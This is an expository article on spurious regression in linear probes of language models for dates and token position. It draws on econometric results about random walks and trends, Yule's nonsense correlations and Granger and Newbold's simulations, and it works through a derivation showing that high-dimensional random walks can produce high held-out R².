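# Spurious regression in linear probes for time and position in language models

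## What a linear probe for time measures

A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts a chosen quantity from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers use probes on large language models to find out what information a model carries at each stage of its processing. Several groups have applied them to time, to predict the year in which a historical figure died, the position of a word in a text, or the stage of training at which a fact entered the data. Economists have known since the 1920s that a regression between two unrelated series can fit closely merely because both drift over time, a problem they call spurious regression.

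*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports that probes of three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 model predict historical figures' years of death with an R² between 0.785 and 0.835, so the predictions account for roughly 80% of the variance in the true years. The model could have encoded time, or its activations and the years could merely share a trend. R² alone is not enough to tell which is true, partly because of how a probe works and partly because of how trending data behave.

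### Activations and the ridge probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to each vector, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. A token's vector after a given layer is its activation at that layer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that the model computes its next token from the last token's activation after the final layer. A probe reads the activation at the same position, possibly from an earlier layer, without changing the model.

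For a name such as "Dante Alighieri", Gurnee and Tegmark take the activation at the last token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this is the first position where the activation can reflect the whole name. The choice matters because names are rarely a single token. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that 97% of the names in one comparison had more than one token, with a median of three.

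With *n* names and *d* numbers per activation, the data form a table *A* of *n* rows and *d* columns, and the years form a column *Y*. Ordinary least squares picks the weights *W* that make the squared prediction error as small as possible. Ridge regression, the usual choice for probes, adds a charge for large weights:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

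Here *I* is the identity matrix and λ is the penalty, which controls how strongly large weights are discouraged. Suppose each activation is a single number, and three names have activations of −1, 0 and 1 and years 10 below the average, at the average and 10 above it. The formula then gives a weight of 20/(2 + λ). Without a penalty, the weight is 10 and the fit is exact. With λ = 2, the weight falls to 5 and the probe predicts deviations of −5, 0 and 5 from the average year. The penalty worsens the fit to the training names, but it is used because it may improve predictions for other names.

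Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training names. For each candidate λ, the method fits the probe on all the names but one, predicts the year for the name left out, and repeats this for every name. It then keeps the λ with the smallest total error. For ridge regression, an algebraic shortcut makes the thousands of refits unnecessary. Barenholtz uses a variant of this procedure, with 29 candidate penalties between 0.01 and 100,000 for the language models' activations, and adds an intercept so that predictions need not centre on zero. Neither study uses the test names to choose λ.

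The score compares the probe's errors with those of a constant guess at the mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

If three people died in 1800, 1850 and 1900, guessing the mean, 1850, for each gives a total squared error of 5,000. Predictions of 1810, 1850 and 1880 give 500, a tenth as much, so R² is 0.9. Predictions in reverse order, 1900, 1850 and 1800, give 20,000, four times as much, so R² is −3.

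An in-sample R², computed on the same names that trained the probe, provides very little information. MATILDA's *Deterministic trends*, a page on a Utrecht University methods site, describes the limiting case, in which a polynomial in time with as many coefficients as there are observations passes through every point of a series. Probes on the Llama-2 models have between 4,096 and 8,192 weights. Without a penalty, such a probe could fit four thousand names perfectly even if their years were random. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the high dimensionality of activations puts probes at considerable risk of finding spurious correlations.

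Measuring R² on names held out of the probe's training removes most of that worry, though the number of activation dimensions still matters. Barenholtz notes that a probe's R² grows with the number of features, and therefore also compares the language models with 300-dimensional word vectors after reducing the activations to 300 components.

A probe can score well on held-out data without recovering a fine-grained timeline. If the years of death in a data set have a standard deviation of 500 years, an R² of 0.8 leaves a typical error of about 224 years. If deaths fell evenly within each century, a probe that recovered only the right century and always guessed its midpoint would have a typical error of about 29 years and an R² above 0.99.

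### What "time" stands for

The best-known targets are the dates of people, works and events, which Gurnee and Tegmark study. Probes can also target position within a text. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports probes for a token's position within a window of about 8,000 tokens. These probes are small two-layer networks, which are more flexible than linear probes. Their score is the improvement over a constant guess, which has an average error of 2,016 tokens. The constant guess is the baseline, as the mean is in R², but the score uses absolute errors instead of squared errors.

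Elapsed time differs from position. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026), documents switch between English and German every three sentences, and ridge probes predict how many sentences have passed since the last switch. The target repeats 0, 1, 2, so a slow drift across a document could not by itself produce a good fit.

Time can also mean the order in which a model received its training data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six data sets in sequence, each about different entities. They then trained logistic regression probes, which predict a class, whereas ridge probes predict a number. The probes distinguished entities in the first data set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

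### Trend, random walk, stationarity, autocorrelation

A deterministic trend is a component that is a fixed function of time. The simplest example is a straight line with noise around it, $y_t = b_0 + b_1 t + \varepsilon_t$. With an intercept of 10, a slope of 2 and noise of +1, −1, 0 and +1, the first four values are 13, 13, 16 and 19. The noise at one time does not affect the value at the next. A token's position (1, 2, 3, 4, and so on) is a linear trend with no noise.

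In a random walk, $y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, every shock stays in the series permanently. If the walk starts at zero, shocks of +1, +1, −1 and +1 give the values 1, 2, 1 and 2. If each shock is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the standard deviation of the walk is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, notes that random walks typically show long stretches of apparent trend and then change direction unpredictably. The forecast for the next value is the last value. Econometricians say that such a series has a unit root, because the coefficient on the previous value is one.

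The two kinds of trend can occur together. MATILDA's *Deterministic versus stochastic trends* works through a random walk that also gains a constant δ at each step. The walk's value at time *t* is the starting value plus δ*t*, which is a straight line, plus the sum of all shocks so far, which is a random walk. Over a short stretch, a plot may not show which part produced a rise.

A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not depend on absolute time. Weak stationarity, as defined in Penn State's course notes *Time Series Basics*, requires a constant mean, a constant variance, and a correlation between two values that depends only on the gap between them. Coin tosses scored as +1 and −1 are stationary, since toss 5 and toss 5,000 both have mean zero and variance one. Their running total is not, because its variance grows with every toss. According to Duke University's *Stationarity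 and differencing*, a series without a well-defined mean or variance has no well-defined correlations with other variables either. One can still compute a correlation from a sample, but it describes that stretch of data and may not hold for the next.

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with itself at an earlier time. In Penn State's example, the yearly number of large earthquakes over 99 years, the correlation is 0.54 between adjacent years, 0.42 between years two apart and 0.06 between years eight apart. In the simplest model, each value is φ times the previous one plus a random shock, and the autocorrelation at distance *h* is $\phi^h$. With φ = 0.6, it is 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22 at the first three distances and soon approaches zero. With φ = 0.99, it is still 0.37 at a distance of 100. That series is stationary, but over a few hundred tokens it would be hard to tell from a random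 walk.

### Three ways to misread a good fit

The word "spurious" covers more than one failure here. (The "deep spurious regression" of Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, is a different problem again: shortcut learning, in which a network that predicts a continuous quantity relies on an attribute, such as a background colour, whose link to the target is unreliable outside the training data.)

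*Cointegration and spurious regression*, a teaching paper, defines spurious regression, in the econometric sense, as the incorrect detection of a relationship between independent series. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* illustrates it by regressing air passenger numbers in Australia on rice production in Guinea. The R² over 42 years is 0.958 because both series rise. Such fits may forecast tolerably for a short while, but they generally fail after that. There is only one historical record of Guinean rice harvests, but one can simulate any number of pairs of independent random walks, and weights fitted to one pair have no predictive value for the next.

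A fresh draw exposes this failure, but what counts as one depends on what the probe predicts. For position or elapsed time, it is a new document, because neighbouring tokens in the same document share any drift in the text. For training order, it is a new training run, because held-out entities from the same run share its chance effects. It therefore matters that Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with different data and found the stages in the same order along roughly the same direction. For dates, a random set of held-out names is already close to a fresh draw, because the model processes each name separately and no shock carries over from Cleopatra to Dante.

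Shared-trend confounding persists in a new sample because the association between activations and time is real, but it is due to something else that changes with time. Barenholtz suggests vocabulary, since texts tend to describe historical figures in the words of their eras. Barenholtz replaced the activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it. The average of the vectors in a person's name, with no language model involved, predicted year of death with a held-out R² of 0.42 to 0.57. That is well below the Llama-2 figures, and Barenholtz presents it as a lower bound on what word associations can support. The result shows that a probe can reach a substantial held-out R² on dates without anything one would want to call a timeline, though it does not rule out that the models hold something more.

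Gurnee and Tegmark describe a related problem with probes for location. If a model had a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, a probe could weight each feature by its country's coordinates and add them up, which would place every city at the centre of its country. The geography would then be in the probe's weights and not in the model. A probe could do the same for dates if the model had a feature for each century, and the arithmetic above shows how high such a probe could score.

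One could argue that a model trained only on text has little besides vocabulary from which to learn dates, so its representation of time is just a combination of the words typical of each era. Whether a probe measures time or vocabulary then matters only for texts whose vocabulary doesn't match their date, such as a 2015 novel set at the Tudor court. If a probe for publication dates places that novel in the sixteenth century, it has been tracking period language.

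Whether a probe reads time is a separate question from whether the model uses what the probe reads. Gurnee and Tegmark say that decodable information need not be information the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses, because a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. A model might encode dates accurately and never use them, or it might rely heavily on a feature that looks like time to a researcher using a probe but actually tracks period vocabulary.

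The training-order experiments suggest how unused information could persist. After the six stages, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for 30 more passes through all six data sets mixed together, so nothing in the objective rewarded keeping them apart. A probe could still tell first-stage from last-stage entities with about 63% accuracy. They tentatively suggest that training creates no pressure to erase a distinction that does not interfere with it.

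## How unrelated trending series give a high R²

A regression can be spurious with only two series and one weight, rather than the thousands of weights in a probe, and much of the econometric theory concerns this simpler case. With an intercept and one regressor (the series used to predict the other), the in-sample R² is the square of the correlation *r* between the two series. Results about nonsense correlations therefore also apply to R².

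### Yule's fluke

*Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) gives the classic example. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages celebrated in the Church of England and the death rate both fell. Their correlation over those 46 years is 0.9512, so R² is about 0.90. If the years were independent draws and the quantities unrelated, *r* would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√46, or 0.147. The observed value is more than six times that, and Yule put the odds against it arising by chance at many millions to one.

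Yule nevertheless thought the correlation was a fluke, and that the usual formula gave a badly wrong estimate of how often such flukes occur. Other writers attributed such correlations to the "common influence of the time-factor", but Yule did not regard time as a cause and thought the phrase was only a vague reference to some third quantity.

The formula assumes that each year's value is unrelated to the one before, which is not true of death rates. Yule showed how much this matters with two sine waves a quarter of a period apart, whose correlation over a full period is zero. Over a short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 if both are rising or both falling, and close to −1 otherwise. The most common correlations over short stretches are therefore the ones furthest from the true value of zero.

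Yule then drew random numbers by hand, using playing cards and later numbered counters, and computed 600 correlations between ten-value samples for each kind of series. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32 for the raw draws, as the formula predicts, and 0.51 for running totals of the draws, which are random walks. For smoother series, in which one rise tends to follow another, about 58% of the correlations were beyond ±0.8, and over a third were beyond ±0.9.

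The summed series all tend to slope up or down. Suppose that the first of ten values is one unit above the sample's mean. If the values are independent draws, the other nine each lie 0.11 below the mean on average, with no slope among them. If the values come from a random walk, their expected values fall steadily, and the tenth lies 0.58 below the mean. Two sloping samples correlate positively if they slope in the same direction and negatively if they slope in opposite directions.

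Yule expected the correlation between marriages and mortality to disappear in a much longer record. A longer record does remove the correlation between the sine waves, because they repeat, but it doesn't do so for random walks, although no one proved this for sixty years.

### Fifty values, a hundred trials

Granger and Newbold (1974) wrote *Spurious regressions in econometrics* in response to published economic equations that combined a very high R² with strongly autocorrelated errors. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each walk 50 values long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. For each regression they recorded the size of the t statistic, which is the estimated weight divided by its standard error. By convention, a t statistic beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level, because unrelated data with independent errors would produce one that large only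 about 5% of the time.

The t statistic exceeded the usual threshold of 2 in about three-quarters of the trials with random walks. Its average size was 4.5, while textbook theory predicts 0.8. Granger and Newbold calculated that the threshold would have to be 11.2 to keep false findings at 5%.

They then regressed one random walk on up to five others, all independent of it and of each other. The R² values below are adjusted for the number of regressors, so their rise is not just the automatic gain from adding more.

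| Regressors | Trials with a "significant" fit | Average R² | Trials with R² above 0.7 | Average Durbin-Watson statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 5% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 8% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 34% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 37% | 0.88 |

With five irrelevant regressors, more than a third of the trials gave an R² above 0.7. A probe has thousands.

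When Granger and Newbold regressed the changes in the walks on each other, instead of their levels, the average R² was within about 0.01 of zero and the rate of false findings fell to between 2% and 10%. The changes are independent shocks, so the textbook theory applies to them. Adding independent noise to every value of every series helped much less, and regressions on the levels still produced false findings in 64% of trials with one regressor and 90% with five.

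The last column of the table is the warning sign that Granger and Newbold recommended. The Durbin-Watson statistic measures whether neighbouring errors resemble each other. If $e_t$ is the residual at time *t*, the observed value minus the fitted one, then

$$d = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{n}(e_t - e_{t-1})^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2} \approx 2(1 - \hat\rho_1)$$

where $\hat\rho_1$ is the correlation between adjacent residuals. Unrelated residuals give a *d* near 2. Residuals that drift slowly have small differences between neighbours, and *d* is near 0. If two walks are unrelated, the regression cannot remove the wandering of the one it tries to predict, so the residuals wander too.

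One of their examples from published work used British data for 1947 to 1962. A regression of consumption on autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on income) and the money stock had an R² of 0.99 and a *d* of 0.59. The same regression on yearly changes had a corrected R² of −0.03 and a *d* of 2.21.

A famous rule of thumb from this work, according to the econometrics software maker Estima, is to suspect a spurious regression whenever R² exceeds *d*. This rule is too lenient. The average R² is below the average *d* in every row of the table, so a typical spurious fit between random walks would pass. Granger and Newbold themselves were stricter, and held that an equation with strongly autocorrelated residuals is misspecified, whatever its R².

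### Why a longer series does not help

More data normally makes it easier to tell that a correlation is accidental, because accidental correlations between series of independent values shrink as the sample grows. The threshold for significance shrinks at the same rate, so about 5% of these correlations exceed it at any sample size. Accidental correlations between random walks don't shrink with more data, but the threshold still does, so a growing share of them appear significant.

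Two unrelated random walks are as likely to have a high correlation over 10,000 steps as over 100. The longer walks have proportionally longer swings, so a plot of 10,000 steps looks like a plot of 100 steps when both are scaled to the same size. Rescaling the plots doesn't change the correlation.

The formula for *r* shows the same thing:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)(y_t - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)^2 \, \sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2}}$$

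For independent draws, the denominator grows in proportion to *n*. The products in the numerator are positive and negative at random and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only like √*n*, and the ratio shrinks like 1/√*n*. In a random walk, values are typically about √*n* away from the mean, so each product is of order *n*. Each walk also stays on one side of its mean for long stretches, so the products keep the same sign for much of the record. The numerator is then a sum of *n* terms of order *n* that do not cancel, so it grows like *n*². The denominator also grows like *n*², so the ratio does not tend to shrink.

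The econometrician Peter Phillips turned this into a theorem in 1986. In the limit of many small steps, a random walk becomes a continuous random path called Brownian motion. Write $\tilde W_1$ and $\tilde W_2$ for two independent Brownian motions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with its own average subtracted. As *n* grows, the distribution of *r* approaches that of

$$\theta = \frac{\int_0^1 \tilde W_1(s)\,\tilde W_2(s)\,ds}{\sqrt{\int_0^1 \tilde W_1(s)^2\,ds \, \int_0^1 \tilde W_2(s)^2\,ds}}$$

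This expression does not depend on *n*, so R² converges to the random variable θ² rather than to zero. According to *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021), the distribution of θ covers the whole range from −1 to 1, so R² can take any value between 0 and 1 however long the series is.

The t statistic behaves even worse. With one regressor it is a function of *r* and *n*:

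$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.5 is unremarkable for two random walks, but it gives a *t*-statistic of 4.0 with 50 values and 40.8 with 5,000. Because *r* does not shrink as *n* grows, *t* grows like √*n*, and the probability of a false finding approaches 100%. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*, credit Phillips with this explanation of the apparent significance in Granger and Newbold's simulations.

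Phillips identified the limit, but its exact variance remained unknown for three more decades. Ernst and colleagues found it as a double integral:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) = \int_0^\infty\!\!\int_0^{a} g(a)\,g(b)\,\frac{h(a)-h(b)}{a^2-b^2}\;db\,da, \qquad g(u) = \sqrt{\frac{u^3}{\sinh u}}, \qquad h(u) = \frac{1-u\coth u}{u^2}$$

The integral has no elementary solution, but numerically it equals 0.240522, so the standard deviation of θ is 0.49. Since θ averages zero, its variance is also the average R². Two long, independent random walks therefore have an average R² of about 0.24, close to the 0.26 that Granger and Newbold found at length 50. In a simulation with 10,000 steps, Ernst and colleagues found that the middle 95% of correlations fell between −0.83 and 0.83, so one pair in twenty had an R² above 0.69. If each series were 10,000 independent draws instead, that threshold would be 0.0004.

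For *n* independent pairs of unrelated values, R² averages 1/(*n* − 1), so five pairs give 0.25, close to the 0.24 for random walks. By this measure, two random walks of any length provide about as much information about their relationship as five independent pairs of observations.

The shape of a typical walk explains why the number is so small. A random walk, minus its mean, is a sum of waves of random height. The slowest wave runs once from high to low, or from low to high, over the whole record. The expected variances of the waves are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on (the same sequence appears among the eigenvalues in Ernst and colleagues' proof), so the slowest wave accounts for 61% of the expected variance and the next for 15%. A longer record stretches the waves without adding any important new ones. The correlation between two walks depends mostly on whether their slowest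 waves run in the same direction, which happens by chance about half the time.

Replacing the values with their ranks removes the influence of extreme values but does not solve the problem either. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, derived the limits for the two standard rank correlations. Spearman's, which applies the usual formula to ranks, has a limiting variance of 0.222, barely below the 0.241 for the ordinary correlation. Kendall's, which counts how often two series order a pair of times in the same way, has a limiting variance of 0.108, but its values are generally smaller. At a length of 2,000, the conventional significance thresholds are 0.044 for Spearman's and 0.029 for Kendall's, while typical correlations between independent walks are about ten times as large. Xie and Zhu prove that both tests reject independence with a probability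 that approaches one as the series get longer.

### Series with a limited memory

A shock permanently shifts the level of a random walk, but its effect on an autocorrelated stationary series fades over time. For the stationary series, the choice between R² and the t statistic matters a great deal.

Take two independent series in which each value is φ times the previous one plus a fresh shock. As *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation of two AR(1) processes* (2023) notes, their correlation does settle around zero, with a normal distribution. For long series, its variance follows a formula by the statistician Maurice Kendall that Granger and Newbold quote. If both series have the same φ, it is

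$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

With φ = 0.9 the second factor is 9.5, so 10,000 values with that much memory are worth about 1,050 independent ones. The average R² is then about 0.001. (Granger and Newbold also apply the formula to series of 20 values and get an average R² of 0.47. That is almost certainly too high, since even random walks average only about 0.24.)

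Longer series do not correct the t statistic in the same way. The correlation and the threshold both shrink like 1/√*n*, so the correlation stays about three times too large for the threshold at every length. Wu, You and Zou (2016), in *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, simulated this case 10,000 times at each of several lengths. With φ = 0.9 in both series, the usual test gave a false positive in 44% of trials at length 50 and in 53% at length 10,000. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (2001), in *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, also found the problem at every sample size they tried. Without a trend, the problem arises only when both series have memory. When only one did, Wu and colleagues found false positives at about the correct rate of 5%.

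Researchers usually report a probe's R², so limited memory is a problem mainly when the text is short compared with the memory. At φ = 0.99, the formula gives an average R² of about 0.01 over 8,000 tokens. Over 100 tokens it gives roughly 1, which is impossible for an average R². The approximation fails there because the series behaves much like a random walk over so short a stretch.

### Straight lines

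Two series with deterministic linear trends always have an R² of 1, even if the quantities are unrelated. If *x* = *a* + *bt* and *y* = *c* + *gt*, and neither slope is zero, solving the first equation for *t* and substituting into the second gives *y* as an exact linear function of *x*, so the correlation is +1 or −1.

Noise has little effect on this. For example, series A is 10 + 2*t* with noise of +1, −1, 0, −1 and +1. Series B is 20 + 3*t* with noise of −1, +2, 0, −2 and +1. The two sets of noise have a correlation of exactly zero.

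| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 16 |
| B | 22 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 36 | 29 |
| A minus its mean | −3 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B minus its mean | −7 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The products of the deviations are 21, 3, 0, 1 and 35, which add up to 60. The squared deviations add up to 44 for A and 100 for B. R² is therefore 60²/(44 × 100), or 0.82. The t statistic is 3.67, above the 5% threshold of 3.18 for five observations, so the fit counts as significant even though it comes entirely from the two slopes.

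The Durbin-Watson statistic does not detect the problem here. The regression of A on B has a slope of 0.6 and leaves residuals of 1.2, −2.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Their squares add up to 8 and the squared differences between neighbours to 19.04, so *d* is 2.38. In longer series of this kind, the fitted slope makes the two trends cancel almost exactly, leaving only independent noise in the residuals. A *d* close to 2 therefore rules out autocorrelated errors as a cause of a spurious fit, but not a shared linear trend.

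Wu and colleagues simulated pairs of independent trending series, each with only 50 values, a slope of 0.2 per step and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The usual test found a relationship between the two series in all 10,000 trials. When the noise was strongly autocorrelated (φ = 0.9), it found one in 98% of trials.

Two series with fixed linear trends correlate with the same sign in every new sample. Drawing a new sample therefore doesn't reveal that they are unrelated, as it can for two independent random walks, whose correlation changes from sample to sample. Ernst and colleagues call the correlation between independent walks "volatile" and reserve "spurious" for series that both depend on a third. Most econometricians use "spurious regression" for both cases.

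### Time as one of the two series

In all these examples, both series change over time. When a probe's target is a token's position, one of the two series is time itself, which is a straight line without noise.

Suppose that one coordinate of the activations follows a random walk with zero average drift through a document. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied the equivalent regression, which predicts the random walk from time. They report that conventional tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend where none exists, and that R² is around 0.44 regardless of the length of the series.

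They regressed the walk on time, while a probe regresses time on the walk. With one regressor, R² is the same either way because the correlation is the same in both directions. A one-dimensional probe for position, fitted without a penalty and scored on a single document, would therefore reach an average R² of about 0.44 from a coordinate that carries no information about position in any other document. The average would be about the same for 50 tokens as for 8,000. By the measure used above, about three independent observations would give the same R².

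The figure is higher than the 0.24 for two walks because a straight line fits a random walk unusually well. Over 98% of a line's variance lies in a single slow wave, which also holds 61% of a walk's variance. Two walks can differ in their faster waves as well as in their overall trend, and a line has almost no faster waves.

If the coordinate also gains a small constant amount at every step, R² climbs towards 1 as the number of tokens *n* increases, because the trend grows like *n* and the random wandering only like √*n*. With a gain of one-fifth of a typical shock, R² will usually exceed 0.9 after 1,000 tokens. If the gain is the same in every document, this fit is not a fluke, because the coordinate also predicts position in new text. The gain might come from the model counting tokens or from something in the text that accumulates.

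Fitting one weight to many documents at once weakens the random-walk effect, because the documents drift in different directions and the drifts largely cancel. The R² of 0.44 is therefore a guide only to what one long text can produce. It is not an estimate of the score of a probe trained on thousands of short texts, and it does not apply to probes for the dates of historical figures, because no drift connects one name to the next.

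Unlike R², the Durbin-Watson statistic depends on which series is the target. In *Trends versus random walks in time series analysis*, Durlauf and Phillips (1988) analysed regressions that use time as the regressor and wrongly attribute a random walk to a time trend. They showed that standard F tests of overall fit cannot properly distinguish a random walk from a time trend, and that the Durbin-Watson statistic is a valuable indicator of whether a series is stationary.

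When time is the target instead, even a coordinate that does track position can give a low *d*, as a short calculation (not taken from these papers) shows. Suppose the coordinate equals position plus independent noise. The regression minimises its error by shrinking its predictions towards the middle of the document, so they are too late for early tokens and too early for late ones. The residuals therefore trend with position even though the noise does not. In a long document, the correlation between adjacent residuals is about 1 − R², and *d* is about 2R². An R² of 0.3 would thus give a *d* of 0.6, which looks like a spurious regression. Regressing the same coordinate on position gives a *d* near 2, whereas a random walk gives a *d* near 0 whichever variable is the target.

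To use the statistic on a position probe, a researcher should therefore take the coordinate the probe reads, regress it on position, and examine the residuals in text order. Even then, a low value is only a reason for suspicion, because a representation that really tracks position would also have autocorrelated errors if its noise depended on the passage's topic.

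## What changes when the regressors are thousands of activations

A single random walk fits time with an average R² of 0.44. A probe on a Llama-2 model can combine at least 4,096 coordinates, and if these drift independently, the probe can fit time almost perfectly. The fit can also extend to held-out dates, so a high R² on those dates is weaker evidence against drift than against ordinary overfitting.

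### Enough random walks can trace any curve

In Granger and Newbold's simulations, R² rose with each irrelevant random walk added to the regression. *New Tools for Understanding Spurious Regressions* (Phillips, 1998) shows that the fit can become as close as one likes. Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous curve over a fixed interval this closely, and Phillips extended the result to Wiener processes, or Brownian motions. A weighted sum of enough independent walks can therefore trace any continuous curve, including the straight line that represents time. According to *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009), the t statistics in such regressions grow like the square root of the sample size, as they do when one walk is regressed on another.

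Fixed curves can also reproduce a random walk. As Phillips shows in *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics*, Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1 is a sum of sine waves:

$$B(r) = \sqrt{2}\,\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\sin\left[(k-\tfrac12)\pi r\right]}{(k-\tfrac12)\pi}\,\xi_k$$

Only the coefficients $\xi_k$, which are independent normal draws, differ from one walk to the next. Phillips fitted 175 deterministic curves of this kind to nearly three centuries of British producer prices and long-term interest rates. The fit followed prices closely, which Phillips attributes to the large number of curves.

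In *Spurious Regression Unmasked*, Phillips (1996) concludes from this that no regression between trending series is spurious, because each validly represents one series in terms of others. This is reasonable for describing data already observed, since the weighted sum does reproduce the curve. But the coefficients are random and a new set of walks needs new ones, whereas researchers want a probe whose weights still work on a new draw.

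### Straight lines between the trained dates

The following example is an original derivation, not a published result. Suppose a researcher has one activation vector for each of *T* = 100 dates, in *d* = 4,096 dimensions, and the vectors form a random walk:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t, \qquad x_0 = 0$$

Each coordinate of each step $\xi_t$ is an independent normal draw with variance 1/*d*, so each step has a length of about 1. Every step goes in a random direction, so nothing in the vectors encodes the date.

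In thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular. The dot product of two different steps has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, while the dot product of a step with itself is about 1. The vector for date 3 is the sum of the first three steps, and the vector for date 7 is the sum of the same three and four more. Only the three shared steps contribute much, so the dot product of the two vectors is about 3. In general,

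$$x_s \cdot x_t \approx \min(s,t)$$

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) uses the same fact about steps when there are far more dimensions than steps.

These dot products determine everything the probe predicts. The ridge formula has an equivalent form in which the activations appear only in dot products with each other:

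$$\hat y(x) = x^{\top}A^{\top}(AA^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}Y$$

The probe fits every trained date exactly when the penalty is almost zero. Many sets of weights do this, and the formula gives the one with the smallest squared length $\|w\|^2$. Let $g_i = w \cdot \xi_i$ be how much the prediction rises at step *i*. Because the steps are nearly perpendicular and have length 1, $\|w\|^2$ is approximately the sum of the $g_i^2$.

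If dates 2 and 4 are in the training set and date 3 is not, the prediction must rise by 2 over two steps. The probe minimizes the sum of the squared rises, which is 1 + 1 = 2 for two rises of 1 and 4 for a rise of 2 followed by none. It therefore splits the rise equally and correctly predicts 3 for date 3. The same argument applies to a gap of any length, so the probe interpolates linearly between trained dates. After the last trained date, no rise is necessary, so the sum is smallest when the prediction stays constant. With an intercept, the prediction is also constant before the first trained date.

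The interpolation is not quite exact, because the steps are not quite perpendicular. If *a* and *b* are the nearest trained dates on either side of a held-out date *t*, then $x_t$ lies on the line between $x_a$ and $x_b$ plus an independent random deviation. The prediction error has a variance of about

$$\frac{\|w\|^2}{d}\cdot\frac{(t-a)(b-t)}{b-a}$$

When the target is the date itself, the prediction rises by 1 at each step, so $\|w\|^2$ is about 100. The table gives results for a probe with an intercept. The typical error is the root mean square error, and R² compares the probe with always guessing the mean of the tested dates.

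| Dates in the test | What the probe predicts | Typical error, in dates | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fifth date (3, 8, 13, … 98) | The right date | 0.1 | 0.99999 |
| A middle block, 41 to 60 | The right date | 0.3 | 0.997 |
| The final block, 81 to 100 | About 80 for all of them | 12 | −3.3 |
| All 100 dates of a new, independent walk | About 1 for all of them | 57 | −2.9 |

A high R² on randomly held-out dates, or on a block from the middle of the record, therefore doesn't rule out drift. A held-out block can distinguish a random walk from a lasting direction for time only if it lies at one end of the record.

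The probe fails on a new walk because its "time direction" is the direction in which the original walk happened to end up. The prediction rises by about 1 at each step, so *w* is approximately the sum of the steps, which is the vector from the first date to the last. For a second walk, that vector is almost perpendicular to the first walk's.

The choice of score matters here too. On the new walk, the predictions stay within a few units of 1, but they follow a small random walk of their own. The squared correlation between predictions and dates doesn't depend on how much the predictions vary, so a study that reported it instead of R² would get an average of about 0.44, the figure that Nelson and Kang found for a random walk and time.

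Real activations do not have 4,096 independent coordinates, but the example also works with fewer. With 200 independent dimensions and 80 trained dates, the typical error for a single held-out date rises from about 0.1 to 0.6, which still gives an R² above 0.999. The example depends on having more independent dimensions than trained dates.

### Why a random walk looks like a timeline

Researchers often plot activations to look for structure before they train a probe. The usual method, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. If the vectors for successive years lie in order along a smooth curve in such a plot, that does not by itself show that the model has a timeline.

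A random walk produces the same picture. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out the principal components of a walk with many more dimensions than steps. Along the *k*th component, the position of the walk at step *t* out of *n* is proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

and that component has the same share of the variance, $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, as the *k*th slowest wave in a single walk. The first 12 components account for about 95%. In a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the paths closely matched these curves. The result does not depend on the distribution of the steps, provided that they have a mean of zero and vary in many more directions than there are steps.

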